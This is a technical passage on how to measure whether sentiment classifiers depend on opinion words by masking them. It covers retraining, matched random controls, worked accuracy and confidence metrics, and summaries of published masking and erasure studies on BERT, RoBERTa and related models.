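They also tried the idea on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and removed the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the uninformative features look important, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative ones.

If accuracy stays high after retraining, the hidden words may have carried no information, or other words may have carried the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues illustrate the second case with "The movie is great. I really liked it." With "great" hidden, "liked" still makes the sentiment obvious. For methods that rank words by importance, they recompute the ranking after each round of masking, so that "liked" ranks higher once "great" is masked. A fixed opinion lexicon avoids part of this problem because it hides both words at once, but it would leave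 a positive phrase like "I'd watch it again" visible.

Retraining on masked reviews can also leak the label. Suppose the tester hides "bad" only in negative reviews, because a method picked it as evidence for that label. The new classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" means "positive". Masking the same fixed list of words in every review avoids this particular clue, but letting a language model that has seen the label choose the words could create it. Choosing words this way did no harm in Li and colleagues' study, which didn't train on the masked texts, but it would be a bad way to prepare data for retraining.

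*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias connected with blurriness and urges caution when using the method to rank techniques that score the importance of input features. This matters less when the tester chooses the words in advance and isn't ranking techniques.

The bigger limitation of remove and retrain is that it tests a new classifier, so it can't show whether the existing classifier depends on opinion words.

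The other approach is to include masked texts in the classifier's original training, so that the tester can run the masking test on the same classifier that will go into use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half of the texts were unchanged and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, from none to all. This did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

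Madsen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with some tokens masked to models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, testing both on texts in which every token was masked. Only the length of such a text is left, so a classifier should do about as well as always choosing the more common label. The models fine-tuned with masking did, but the ordinary models did worse. The researchers think ordinary fine-tuning probably makes a model lose much of what it had learned about mask tokens.

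Hase and colleagues used a similar method, adding to each batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between deletion, [MASK] and the other placeholders almost disappeared.

Classifiers trained in this way also lost less confidence when a search procedure removed the words that mattered most, with a difference of up to 24 points on one dataset. Hase and colleagues read this as evidence that unfamiliar input had inflated the earlier figures. Training with missing words may also have taught the models to make better use of the remaining ones, so that they really did depend less on any one word. The numbers are compatible with both explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. Either way, the result for a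 classifier trained with missing words doesn't apply to one trained on complete text.

### The matched random control

Most testers cannot change the classifier, so a matched random control is the practical option. It repeats the test but hides the same number of other words, chosen at random from those similar to the opinion words in word class and frequency. If placeholders disrupt the classifier wherever they appear, accuracy will fall in the control too, and the tester can subtract that drop from the one caused by masking opinion words.

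Random controls are standard in this research because they help show how much an effect depends on which parts are replaced. To check their ranking of connections in GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues took the 400 ranked most important and replaced what those connections normally carry with what they carry on masked text. Performance on Yelp reviews fell by 85%, but it also fell by 61% when the 400 connections were picked at random.

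The control in most published studies picks from all the tokens in a text. That makes it too easy to beat, because many of the hidden tokens will be words like "the" and "of", and losing those matters little. Opinion words are often adjectives, and some are fairly rare. A fair control hides words of the same kind. Take this invented sentence:

> The long second act has a dull script and a superb score.

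The main test hides "dull" and "superb". The control hides "long" and "second", which are also adjectives, and leaves the opinions visible.

To build the control, the tester runs a program that marks each word's part of speech and counts how often each word occurs in a large sample of similar text. For every listed word in a review, the program then randomly picks an unlisted word from the same review with the same part of speech and a similar frequency. It should skip negators if the main test leaves them visible. It should also match the number of tokens, because a word that BERT splits into three tokens takes three placeholders.

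Short texts often have no good match for the opinion word. "It was superb", for example, contains no second adjective. The program can then relax the frequency requirement, followed by the word class requirement, and the report should include how often this happened. If a text has too few other words for any match, it has to be removed from both conditions so that they cover the same reviews.

One random draw can be lucky or unlucky. It costs little to repeat the control 20 times with different words and average the scores.

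Even a well-matched control can bias the result in either direction. Some of its words will carry sentiment that the list missed, such as "unwatchable", and hiding those lowers the control's accuracy and makes opinion words look less important than they are. Opinion words can also look more important than they are, because hiding a word like "superb" may lower the classifier's confidence enough for an odd placeholder to change its answer. Subtracting the control doesn't remove this effect, since the control leaves "superb" visible. A control run with neutral words in place of [MASK] gives some idea of the effect's size.

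### Computing the result on an invented example

In this invented example, a tester has 1,000 reviews, of which 700 contain at least one listed opinion word and 300 contain none. Each group is half positive and half negative, so chance accuracy is 50% in both. On the 700, the classifier scores 94% normally, 76% with the opinion words masked and 90% under the matched random control.

Write $A$ for the normal accuracy, $A_M$ for accuracy with the opinion words masked, $A_R$ for accuracy under the control and $c$ for chance. With $n$ reviews, the main measures are:

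| Measure | Formula | On the 700 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | $A - A_M$ | 94 − 76 = 18 points |
| Excess drop | $(A - A_M) - (A - A_R) = A_R - A_M$ | 18 − 4 = 14 points |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | $(A - A_M)/(A - c)$ | 18/44 = 41% |
| Flip rate | changed answers divided by $n$ | 154/700 = 22% |

Masking opinion words lowers the classifier's accuracy by 18 points, and masking other words lowers it by 4. The excess drop, 14 points, is the part specific to opinion words. Normal accuracy cancels out of the formula, so the excess drop equals the difference in accuracy between the two masked conditions.

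**The drop is smaller over the whole set.** Masking doesn't change the 300 reviews without a listed word, so the classifier still gets 272 of them right (90.7%). Over all 1,000 reviews, it gets 658 + 272 = 930 right before masking and 532 + 272 = 804 right after. The drop is therefore 12.6 points instead of 18, and the excess drop is 9.8 instead of 14. Both sets of figures are correct, but those for the 700 measure the effect of masking on reviews that contain listed words, while those for the whole set also depend on how many reviews contain them.

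A tester can also use the excess drop to compute the share of above-chance accuracy lost. This gives 14/44, or 32%, instead of 41%, so it helps to state which drop was used. The measure becomes unstable when normal accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The flip rate counts every changed answer, whether or not the change was for the worse. In this example, 140 answers go from right to wrong and 14 go from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is the difference between them, 126 out of 700, and the flip rate is the sum, 154 out of 700. A company can compute the flip rate on unlabeled customer reviews, but the rate doesn't distinguish new mistakes from corrections.

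It is also worth reporting accuracy for each label in its own column, because the 76% could be 76% on both positive and negative reviews, or 95% on positive reviews and 57% on negative ones. The second result could occur if the classifier tends to predict "positive" when it has little evidence, and nearly all the drop in accuracy would then be on negative reviews.

### The margin of error

Because both masked conditions use the same reviews, the tester can compare them review by review. Of the 700 reviews, the classifier gets 510 right in both conditions and 48 wrong in both. These say nothing about the difference. Another 120 are right only under the control, and 22 are right only when the opinion words are masked. The excess drop is (120 − 22)/700, which is 14%. With $b = 120$ and $d = 22$, its standard error is

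$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + d - \frac{(b-d)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{700}\sqrt{142 - \frac{98^2}{700}} \approx 0.0162.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 14 ± 3.2 points, or roughly 11 to 17. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would give ± 3.9 points, which is wider than necessary. With 100 reviews and the same proportions, the paired interval would be about 14 ± 8.4 points.

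The formula assumes one random draw for the control. With 20 draws, the tester can compute the share of draws in which the classifier was right for each review, and subtract 1 if it was also right with the opinion words masked. Resampling the reviews then gives an interval for the average of these differences. If many reviews come from the same customer or concern the same product, the tester should resample whole customers or products rather than single reviews.

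None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. That doesn't matter if the question is about one classifier that a company already runs. To make a claim about BERT classifiers in general, the tester has to train several with different random starts, as Hase and colleagues did with ten, and report how much the excess drop varies between them.

### Measures based on confidence

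Accuracy misses any change that doesn't alter the answer. A classifier whose probability for "positive" falls from 97% to 62% has lost a lot of its evidence, but its label is the same. Two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, make use of the probabilities. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to label $j$ for the full text $x$, where $j$ is the label it chose for that text. Let $r$ be the selected words, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them. Then

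$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction when the selected words are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. The name "sufficiency" can be confusing because a low value means the words are enough. In a hypothetical example, a classifier's confidence is 97% with the full review, 62% without the opinion words and 91% with the opinion words alone, so comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.06. The opinion words alone preserve most of the confidence, but the classifier still favors the same label without them.

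DeYoung and colleagues designed the measures for rationales, the words that a person or an explanation method marks as the reason for a label. When a method ranks words, they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. The words in an opinion lexicon usually aren't ranked, so one value per text is enough.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need a control as much as accuracy does. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance from how the output changes when words are removed. LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, while words picked at random scored 0.058, almost a third as much. The gap was wider for sufficiency, where LIME scored 0.093 and random words 0.330.

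The unfamiliar-input objection applies more strongly to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, because an input such as "dull superb" doesn't resemble a review. Both measures also depend on how a classifier spreads its probabilities. A classifier that gives its predicted label 99.9% on nearly every input can have a comprehensiveness close to zero even after losing much of its evidence. This is another reason the scores are safer for comparing word sets on one classifier than for comparing classifiers.

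### Partial masking and missing answers

Masking all the listed words at once gives a single point. The tester can also hide a quarter of them, then half, then three quarters, and plot accuracy at each step next to the control. A curve that falls only near the end suggests that the reviews repeat themselves and that any one opinion word is often enough. Madsen, Meade and colleagues turn such a pair of curves into one number, which they call the relative area between curves:

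$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the curve for the selected words}}{\text{area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked}}.$$

It is zero if the selected words matter no more than random ones, and at most about 100% for the rankings they tested. They computed it with retraining at every step, and their best ranking method reached 35% for RoBERTa on IMDb. With a fixed list, both curves stop when the listed words run out, so the result isn't comparable with theirs.

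Prompted models can also decline to choose a label, which complicates scoring. In another invented example, a model labels 500 of 700 masked reviews correctly and 60 incorrectly, and answers "unknown" for the other 140. Its accuracy is 71% if "unknown" counts as wrong, 81% if it gets half credit, as a guess would on average, and 89% if the tester leaves those reviews out. Leaving them out makes a model look better the more hard cases it refuses. Half credit gives the figure closest to the accuracy of a classifier that has to pick a label, so the formulas above should use that figure, reported with the number of refusals.

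Madsen, Chandar and Reddy kept only the reviews that a model had labelled correctly before redaction. This suited their purpose of checking the model's own explanations, but in a masking test it would inflate the drop in accuracy, because masking could then only turn right answers into wrong ones. In the main example above, leaving out the 42 reviews that the classifier originally got wrong would raise the drop from 18 points to 21 (140/658).

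## What trained classifiers do when opinion words disappear

Published tests on trained classifiers rarely follow the full procedure above. Researchers have erased single words, deleted every noun or adjective, reworded reviews, and removed sentiment information from inside a network. As of early December 2026, no study seems to have masked the words in a named opinion lexicon and reported how accurately a language model from 2025 or 2026 labels the remaining text. Existing results suggest that losing an opinion word can sharply reduce a classifier's confidence, but that classifiers often still label a text correctly after much of its obvious opinion vocabulary is removed.

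### Erasing one word at a time

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from film-review sentences and measured how much a network's confidence in the right label changed. The sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, from which SST-2 derives, and the networks chose among five labels, from very negative to very positive. A plain recurrent network labeled 45.3% of the sentences correctly and an LSTM 50.1%. A bidirectional LSTM, which processes each sentence in both directions, reached 52.6%, the best result on this task at the time.

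Their measure starts from the negative log-likelihood, $S(e) = -\log P(\text{right label} \mid e)$. It is zero when the network gives the right label for text $e$ a probability of 100%, and it grows as that probability falls. If $S(e, \neg w)$ is the same quantity after erasing the word $w$, and $E$ is the set of test texts that contain $w$, the importance of the word is

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e, \neg w) - S(e)}{S(e)}.$$

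The paper prints the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order. That must be a slip, because with that order no score could exceed 1, and the paper reports scores as high as 104.

Suppose a network gives the right label a probability of 90% with "wonderful" in place and 40% without it. $S$ rises from 0.105 to 0.916, so the score is about 7.7. A word that makes no difference scores 0. A negative score means the network did better without the word, and the lowest possible score is −1.

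| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| excellent | 6.8 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

For all but two of the ten opinion words in the paper's list ("hated" and "love"), erasing the word did more harm the more accurate the network was. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky suggest that the gates in LSTMs help them focus on words that indicate sentiment.

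Part of the pattern may come from the formula, though, because it divides by $S(e)$, which is tiny when a network is confident, and more accurate networks are often more confident. A fall in confidence from 99% to 35% scores about 103, while a fall from 70% to 35% scores only 1.9. The scores also don't show how many answers changed, so they can't be converted into a drop in accuracy.

Comparing words within one network avoids some of this problem. When the researchers ranked every word by importance, the top three were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" for the bidirectional LSTM, and "pathetic", "dreadful" and "brilliant" for the plain network. Nearly all of the top ten words for each network express a judgment. Some of these words are rare, so their scores may rest on only one or two sentences, but the networks clearly learned to give opinion words much more weight than other words.

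### When erasing an opinion word helps

The most useful part of the study for anyone running a masking test is the list of words with negative scores, where the bidirectional LSTM did better without the word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky sort these cases into four patterns:

| Pattern | Example | True label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word describes the film's content and carries no verdict | A film that "evokes shame" in its characters | Positive |
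| The context reverses the word's usual sign | "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" | Very positive |
| The word is ironic, or describes something that should have happened and didn't | "i should be enjoying this" | Negative |
| The word belongs to a concession | "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" | Negative |

Other sentences on the list pose similar problems. Reviewers usually use "skip" to warn people off a film, but one recommends that readers "skip work to see it". Another writes that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to have low expectations. A classifier that treats "best" and "enjoying" as positive will lean towards the wrong label.

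However, a negative score doesn't prove that the network made a mistake. "Revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning that erasing it removed 90% of the negative log-likelihood. The network's probability for the right label might have risen from 10% to 79%, which would correct an error, or from 90% to 99%, in which case the network was already right. In the concession pattern, a good classifier should show some rise, because the sentence contains no praise without "revelatory", and a person would also become more certain that it was negative.

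The list also contains only the most extreme cases in the test set, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. In a full masking test, they would appear among the answers that change from wrong to right. A tester who finds many of these changes should read the sentences, because they are the most likely place to find evidence that the classifier ignores context.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a label. Checking every combination is impossible for a long review, so they trained a second program by trial and error to choose which words to remove. They rewarded it when the label changed and reduced the reward for each extra word it removed.

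A test on TripAdvisor hotel reviews compared a bidirectional LSTM with a memory network, which can look back over the whole review and weight its words and sentences. The reviews average 120 words and have separate ratings for service, location, rooms and value. The memory network was more accurate on all four aspects. In the sample reviews, its label also changed after fewer words were removed, and those words were more often about the aspect being rated. The LSTM sometimes changed its label only after losing passages about other parts of the hotel. The evidence from word removal is a handful of examples rather than a count, but like the sentence experiment, it suggests that the more accurate network depended on fewer and more relevant words.

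### Attention to listed words

With transformers, researchers can look for dependence on opinion words more easily, without changing the text, by reading the attention weights, which control how much each word's representation draws on every other word. Razova, Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov (2021) did this in *Does BERT look at sentiment lexicon?* with RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on news quotations, tweets about banks and social-media posts. Their lexicon contained the 2,313 words that appeared in at least four of nine Russian dictionaries.

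The last layer of RuBERT has twelve attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Razova and colleagues compared the weights on listed words with those on an equal number of unlisted words, which they drew at random ten times. In 75% of the comparisons, the listed words received significantly more attention.

One of their examples shows why this falls short of a masking test. In a short post whose writer had dug up something "cool", the word for "cool" had by far the largest weight, at 0.42, yet RuBERT labeled the post neutral when the true label was positive. A large weight shows that a word's information travels through the network, but the rest of the network can still reduce its effect. Testing whether the label depends on the word requires removing it.

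### RoBERTa without nouns, verbs or adjectives

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) used a program to tag each word's part of speech, then deleted whole word classes, such as nouns, from eight sets of language tasks, including SST-2. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and tested it with the words missing from only the training text, only the test text, or both. RoBERTa scored 94.61% on the intact SST-2 data.

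| Deleted words | Missing in training only | Missing in testing only | Missing in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nouns | 94.04% | 87.27% | 88.76% |
| Verbs | 93.69% | 89.33% | 89.56% |

The middle column is the closest to a masking test, since it shows how a classifier trained on normal text labels damaged text. RoBERTa lost 7.3 points without nouns and 5.3 without verbs. Deleting nouns lowered scores far more on other tasks, by 15 points on MNLI and nearly 22 on a task that matches questions with answers. A film review can evidently still be recognized as praise or complaint without the names of the things it discusses.

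Unfamiliar input explains only a small part of these losses. Training on equally broken text should have restored most of the lost accuracy if broken grammar were the main problem, but it recovered only 1.5 points for nouns and 0.2 for verbs. Those gains amount to about 13 and 2 sentences in a test set of 872, and differences this small could be chance.

The first column shows that RoBERTa learned the task nearly as well without nouns or verbs in its training text, and its accuracy on intact sentences fell by less than a point. It had presumably already learned from pre-training how those words are used.

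Adjectives are closer to opinion words than nouns or verbs are. Removing adjectives from both the training and test text lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, the largest loss for any of the eight word classes. Removing nouns lowered it by 5.8 points, verbs by 5.0 and adverbs by 4.5, while removing conjunctions, determiners, numbers or pronouns changed it by less than one point. English text usually contains fewer adjectives than nouns, so the loss per deleted word was considerably larger for adjectives.

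Talman and colleagues also tested the ordinary RoBERTa on sentences without nouns or adjectives. It labeled 672 of the 872 correctly, or 77.1%, which is 10 points lower than when only the nouns were deleted at test time. Chance is about 50%, so RoBERTa kept roughly 61% of its original advantage over guessing, even though many of the sentences had become nonsense. The figures would be easier to interpret with a matched control that deleted words at random.

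### Opinion words that survived the deletion

Deleting nouns removes opinion words like "masterpiece" and "disaster" along with neutral ones like "camera" and "Tuesday", but leaves opinion adjectives like "awful" in place. Talman and colleagues therefore took each sentence that RoBERTa had labeled correctly and used NRCLex, a tool based on an expanded version of the NRC lexicon, to check whether the remaining words in that lexicon still indicated the right label.

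| Deleted from the test text | Correct answers | Listed words still gave the right label | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nouns | 761 | 383 | 50% |
| Nouns and adjectives | 672 | 125 | 19% |

In the second row, RoBERTa correctly classified 547 sentences where the NRC words gave no signal or the wrong one. It can't have reached those answers by adding up the signs of those words, so it was using something that this count doesn't include.

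RoBERTa may still have been using opinion words after the deletion. The NRC lexicon omits some of them and gives others an unhelpful polarity. The paper's example is "An unclassifiably awful study in self - and audience-abuse", which NRCLex labels positive after the deletion, although the true label is negative. Verbs and adverbs that express a judgment also stayed in the text. Someone would have to read the 547 sentences to check what was left before concluding that RoBERTa worked without opinion words.

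The 383 sentences in the first row don't establish dependence either. A listed word may agree with the right answer without having influenced RoBERTa's choice, and the researchers didn't delete those words to find out. They also checked only the sentences RoBERTa got right. If the surviving listed words had pointed to the right label equally often in the 111 sentences it got wrong, they would explain none of its success. It would also have helped to check how often NRCLex gives the right label on intact sentences.

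In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the first noun or verb in news sentences with a mask token and used pre-trained RoBERTa to predict the missing word. It recovered the exact noun 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. These were ordinary nouns and verbs rather than opinion words, but the results make the worry about [MASK] more concrete. A model that can often restore the exact word can probably infer even more often whether it was positive or negative, since "superb", "wonderful" and "excellent" would all lead to the same label.

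### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies come close to a masking test with a named lexicon, but each differs in an important way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) replaces positive words with negative ones and finds that the first four layers respond most to the change. This shows where in the network opinion words have their effect, but not how well the model would classify text without them.

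*The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) masks ten common positive and ten negative adjectives from the NRC lexicon in tweets, but uses the gaps to train a tool for finding sentiment inside a model. *LEX-EC* (2026) hides most of a text's vocabulary but keeps emotional words and function words such as "the" and "of", and the task is to judge the writer's personality. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) masks either all content words or all function words in posts about stress, so emotion words are never masked on their own.

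The gap in the research is surprising because the experiment needs only a word list, some labeled reviews and access to a model's answers. Researchers could run it on the leading commercial models as easily as on small open ones.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote new texts without emotion words instead of masking words in existing ones. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a photo beside a small urn. A person recognizes grief at once, even though almost none of the words would appear on an emotion word list. The set included 96 such vignettes covering eight emotions, along with 96 neutral texts on the same topics. A check with emotion and sentiment word lists found no emotion words in the great majority of the vignettes.

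Keeman ran the texts through six language models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, separated emotional texts from neutral ones perfectly for all six models. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting vivid storytelling, Keeman also tested it on elaborate neutral narratives. These scored 0.04 on average, while the emotional vignettes scored 0.999.

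Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder without emotion words. AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was close to 1 on texts with emotion words and between 0.93 and 0.99 on the vignettes. It fell by about 5% to 7% for the smallest models and by under 2% for the larger ones.

These results are good evidence that language models can represent the emotion in a situation when no word names it, but weaker evidence about sentiment classifiers in use. A psychologist wrote the vignettes so that the situation would convey the emotion clearly, whereas a masked review contains only what its author happened to write around the opinion words. A probe also measures information available inside a model, which the model may not use in its own answer. Even a model that could classify sentiment without opinion words might depend on them heavily when they are present.

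### Saying the same thing in other words

The experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava described in the first section is not a masking test, though it can look like one because most of its word patterns are small groups of opinion words. One SST-2 group contains "great", "excellent", "fine", "admirable" and "promisingly". Another contains "worst", "cheap" and "lazy". The only SST-2 pattern without a list of opinion words covers phrases such as "not enough" and "too much".

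The rewrites lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by an average of only 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDb. In the study, a pattern counted as a shortcut only if the fall was statistically significant and greater than 3 points.

The experiment allows synonyms and covers very few words compared with a lexicon. Each SST-2 group appears in at most about 3% of the examples with its label, and hundreds of other opinion words remain available.

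The same method can detect dependence on particular words. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to a BERT model trained to recognize toxic comments, and one of the patterns consisted of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Rewrites that removed these insults but were meant to keep the comments toxic lowered the model's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. That figure is an upper limit on the insults' effect, because the rewrites often removed other suspicious patterns too. By contrast, none of the IMDb patterns they tested had a significant effect. "Stupid" also belongs to two of the IMDb patterns.

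Of eight methods meant to make the IMDb classifier ignore eight of its word groups, seven changed its accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. The exception was LEACE, which finds the directions in a network's internal representation that carry a feature and erases them. With LEACE, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2% on IMDb and from 91.4% to 79.9% on Yelp reviews.

Ravuru and Srivastava think LEACE erased the model's general representation of sentiment along with the word groups. That would make sense if BERT represents "great" and "wonderful" similarly, so that erasing one also damages the other. But LEACE also lowered BERT's score by about 15 points on MNLI, where the patterns had nothing to do with sentiment, so some of the damage may come from the method itself.

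### Removing sentiment inside a language model

Other recent studies remove sentiment from a model's internal activations rather than from the text. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) deletes a single direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. This lowered accuracy on SST-2 in three language models, while deleting random directions of the same size did not.

However, this experiment measured the accuracy of a separate classifier, which the researchers had trained to predict sentiment from the model's normal activations. Deleting a direction the classifier relied on was bound to lower its accuracy. The model's own answers might have changed much less.

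Li, Sen and colleagues, whose method for ranking a model's internal connections appears in the previous section, come closest to testing the effect of missing opinion words. In "a sometimes tedious film", they masked "tedious". They then checked GPT-2 Small by making its 400 top-ranked connections carry the signals they carry on masked text. The same check gave similar results in three larger models.

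| Model | Performance lost on Yelp, top 400 connections | Performance lost, 400 random connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 85% | 61% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 83% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% | 61% |
| Llama-2-7B | 81% | 58% |

The gap is 20 to 24 points in all four models, although the largest has more than fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. So these models do use the information that disappears with the chosen words, and some connections carry more of it than others. The experiment changed only part of each network, so the table doesn't measure how much accuracy drops after masking. The sentences used for the ranking were also only five to ten tokens long. Nobody could tell whether "a sometimes [MASK] film" is praise or complaint, so failing on such a fragment doesn't show that a model depends unusually heavily on opinion words.

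*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes emotion vectors, which are directions linked to emotions, from models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models then label 600 SST-2 sentences, half positive and half negative. As a good control, the researchers repeat the test with 50 random removals of matching size. Removing the emotion vectors lowered accuracy by 0.66 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 0.57 points more in the larger. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the larger model, the difference was about the same as the standard deviation across the random removals, which was also 0.57 points.

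The effects were larger on a set of tweets, and for the smaller model they remained significant after correction. Tweets may state feelings more directly than film reviews do, but the two test sets differ in other ways, and the researchers don't attribute the gap to the kind of text alone. The small SST-2 effect is also limited evidence about opinion words in general. "Dull" and "well-made" are judgments of a film rather than names for an emotion, so a model could lose its emotion vectors and still represent both words well.

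## Retraining on masked text to see what the other words carry

Suppose that masking opinion words lowers a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 76%, as in the invented example above. The remaining words may hold little evidence about the label, or they may hold plenty that this classifier never learned to use. Masked retraining, the remove-and-retrain method described earlier, can distinguish these explanations by training and testing a new classifier on masked reviews.

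The new classifier is trained on reviews with opinion words like "superb" masked, so it has to learn from the remaining words. If it reaches 90% accuracy, those words are enough to support 90%, and the original classifier's 76% on masked text comes from what it happened to learn or from its trouble with placeholders. If the new classifier also stops near 76%, there was probably not much else to learn. Either result is about the reviews, because the retraining doesn't involve the original classifier.

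Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, call this kind of study "dataset probing". They point out that scores from masking only at test time are hard to interpret, because a low score might reflect unfamiliar input and a high score might mean the model found another way to the answer. This is a good reason to retrain on masked text when the question is about the data.

A retrained classifier's accuracy is also only a lower bound on how well the masked text can predict sentiment, since a larger model or more training data might give higher accuracy. For a fair comparison, the tester should give the new classifier the same design, number of training reviews and search for good settings as the original, and train it several times.

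### Reading the two drops together

| | Small drop after retraining | Large drop after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Small drop at test time** | The other words carry the sentiment, and the classifier already uses them | The retraining probably went wrong |
| **Large drop at test time** | The other words carry the sentiment, but the classifier makes poor use of them or the placeholders confuse it | The opinion words carry evidence that the rest of the text lacks |

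One would hope for two small drops with long reviews that make the same point several times. A word list with poor recall also produces two small drops, so it's worth checking the list's recall before believing this result.

If accuracy drops a lot when opinion words are masked only at test time, but only a little after retraining on masked text, the results suggest that a different classifier could do better on the same masked text. No other combination of large and small drops suggests this. If masking matched random words lowers accuracy nearly as much at test time, the placeholders are probably causing the drop.

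When performance drops sharply both with opinion words masked only in testing and with them masked in training too, the classifier's heavy dependence on those words is not a flaw, because the rest of the text could not have replaced them. This often happens with single sentences. The RoBERTa tests in the previous section came close to this pattern, since removing nouns only in testing caused a similar loss to removing them in training too.

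If masking opinion words lowers the original classifier's score only slightly at test time, but a classifier retrained on masked text scores much lower, the new classifier must have failed to learn evidence that the masked text still contains. The original classifier's score shows that this evidence is there. The retraining may have failed because the training set was small or the run was unlucky. The higher score is then the better estimate of how well sentiment can be predicted from the remaining words.

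### Restaurant and laptop reviews with the opinions hidden

The most useful retraining experiment for this purpose is in Wagner and Foster's *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2023). It used 4,500 training sentences and 1,484 test sentences from the SemEval 2016 restaurant and laptop reviews. Each example pairs a sentence with one aspect, such as the quality of the food, and the classifier labels the opinion of that aspect as positive, negative or neutral. BERT received the aspect as a question in front of the sentence.

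They used sentiment expressions that people had marked by hand in an earlier project, rather than a word list. A sentiment expression is the wording that conveys the opinion of the aspect in question. In "The display is good quality", it is "good quality". In "All I can say is W-O-W", it is "W-O-W", which no ordinary lexicon would contain.

For each kind of masking, Wagner and Foster trained and tested twelve classifiers, each with a different random start, on text masked that way. They never masked the question about the aspect.

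| What the classifier could see of the sentence | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Only the expression for the aspect in question | 90.1% |
| Only the expressions for all aspects | 87.5% |
| Everything | 84.6% |
| Everything except the expression for the aspect in question | 78.1% |
| Everything except the expressions for all aspects | 72.8% |
| Nothing but placeholders | 69.3% |
| (Always answering "positive") | 65.8% |

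The right baseline is 69.3%, the accuracy with every word of the review masked. Accuracy with no words masked is 84.6%, so the sentence's words add 15.3 points. Masking all the expressions lowers accuracy to 72.8%, which removes 11.8 of those points, or about 77%. Most of what BERT could learn from these sentences was therefore in the marked expressions.

Masking only the relevant opinion expression lowers the score by only 6.5 points, because about 15% of the sentences discuss several aspects. In "Great food and the prices are very reasonable", masking "great" leaves "very reasonable", which describes the prices but happens to give the right answer for the food too. Aspect-level tests should mask the opinions about every aspect, or the remaining ones will make the neutral words look more informative than they are.

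When Wagner and Foster hid a random quarter of each sentence and retrained, accuracy was about 81%. It was about 77% with a random half hidden and about 72% with three quarters hidden. The 11.8-point drop from masking the expressions was thus nearly as large as the drop from masking three quarters of the words at random, although only about a quarter of the expressions took up half of their sentence or more.

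They also masked the quarter of each sentence that LIME, the importance-scoring method described earlier, scored as most important to the ordinary classifier. New classifiers trained on the rest averaged 69.3%, the same as with no text at all.

These percentages probably don't apply directly to masking with an opinion lexicon. The marked expressions include negators and whole phrases such as "leaves much to be desired", and a list of single words would miss many of these. Masking with a lexicon would probably remove less than 77% of the text's contribution.

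### Why seeing less text helped

The 90.1% in the top row is surprising at first because the classifier given only the relevant expression outperformed the one given the whole sentence by 5.5 points.

Part of the explanation is that the annotators had already matched opinions to aspects. To judge the service in the review "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired", an ordinary classifier has to work out which of the two opinions is about the service. This step is unnecessary when only "leaves much to be desired" remains. When the expressions for every aspect were visible, the advantage over full text shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9, so matching opinions to aspects accounts for roughly half of the gain.

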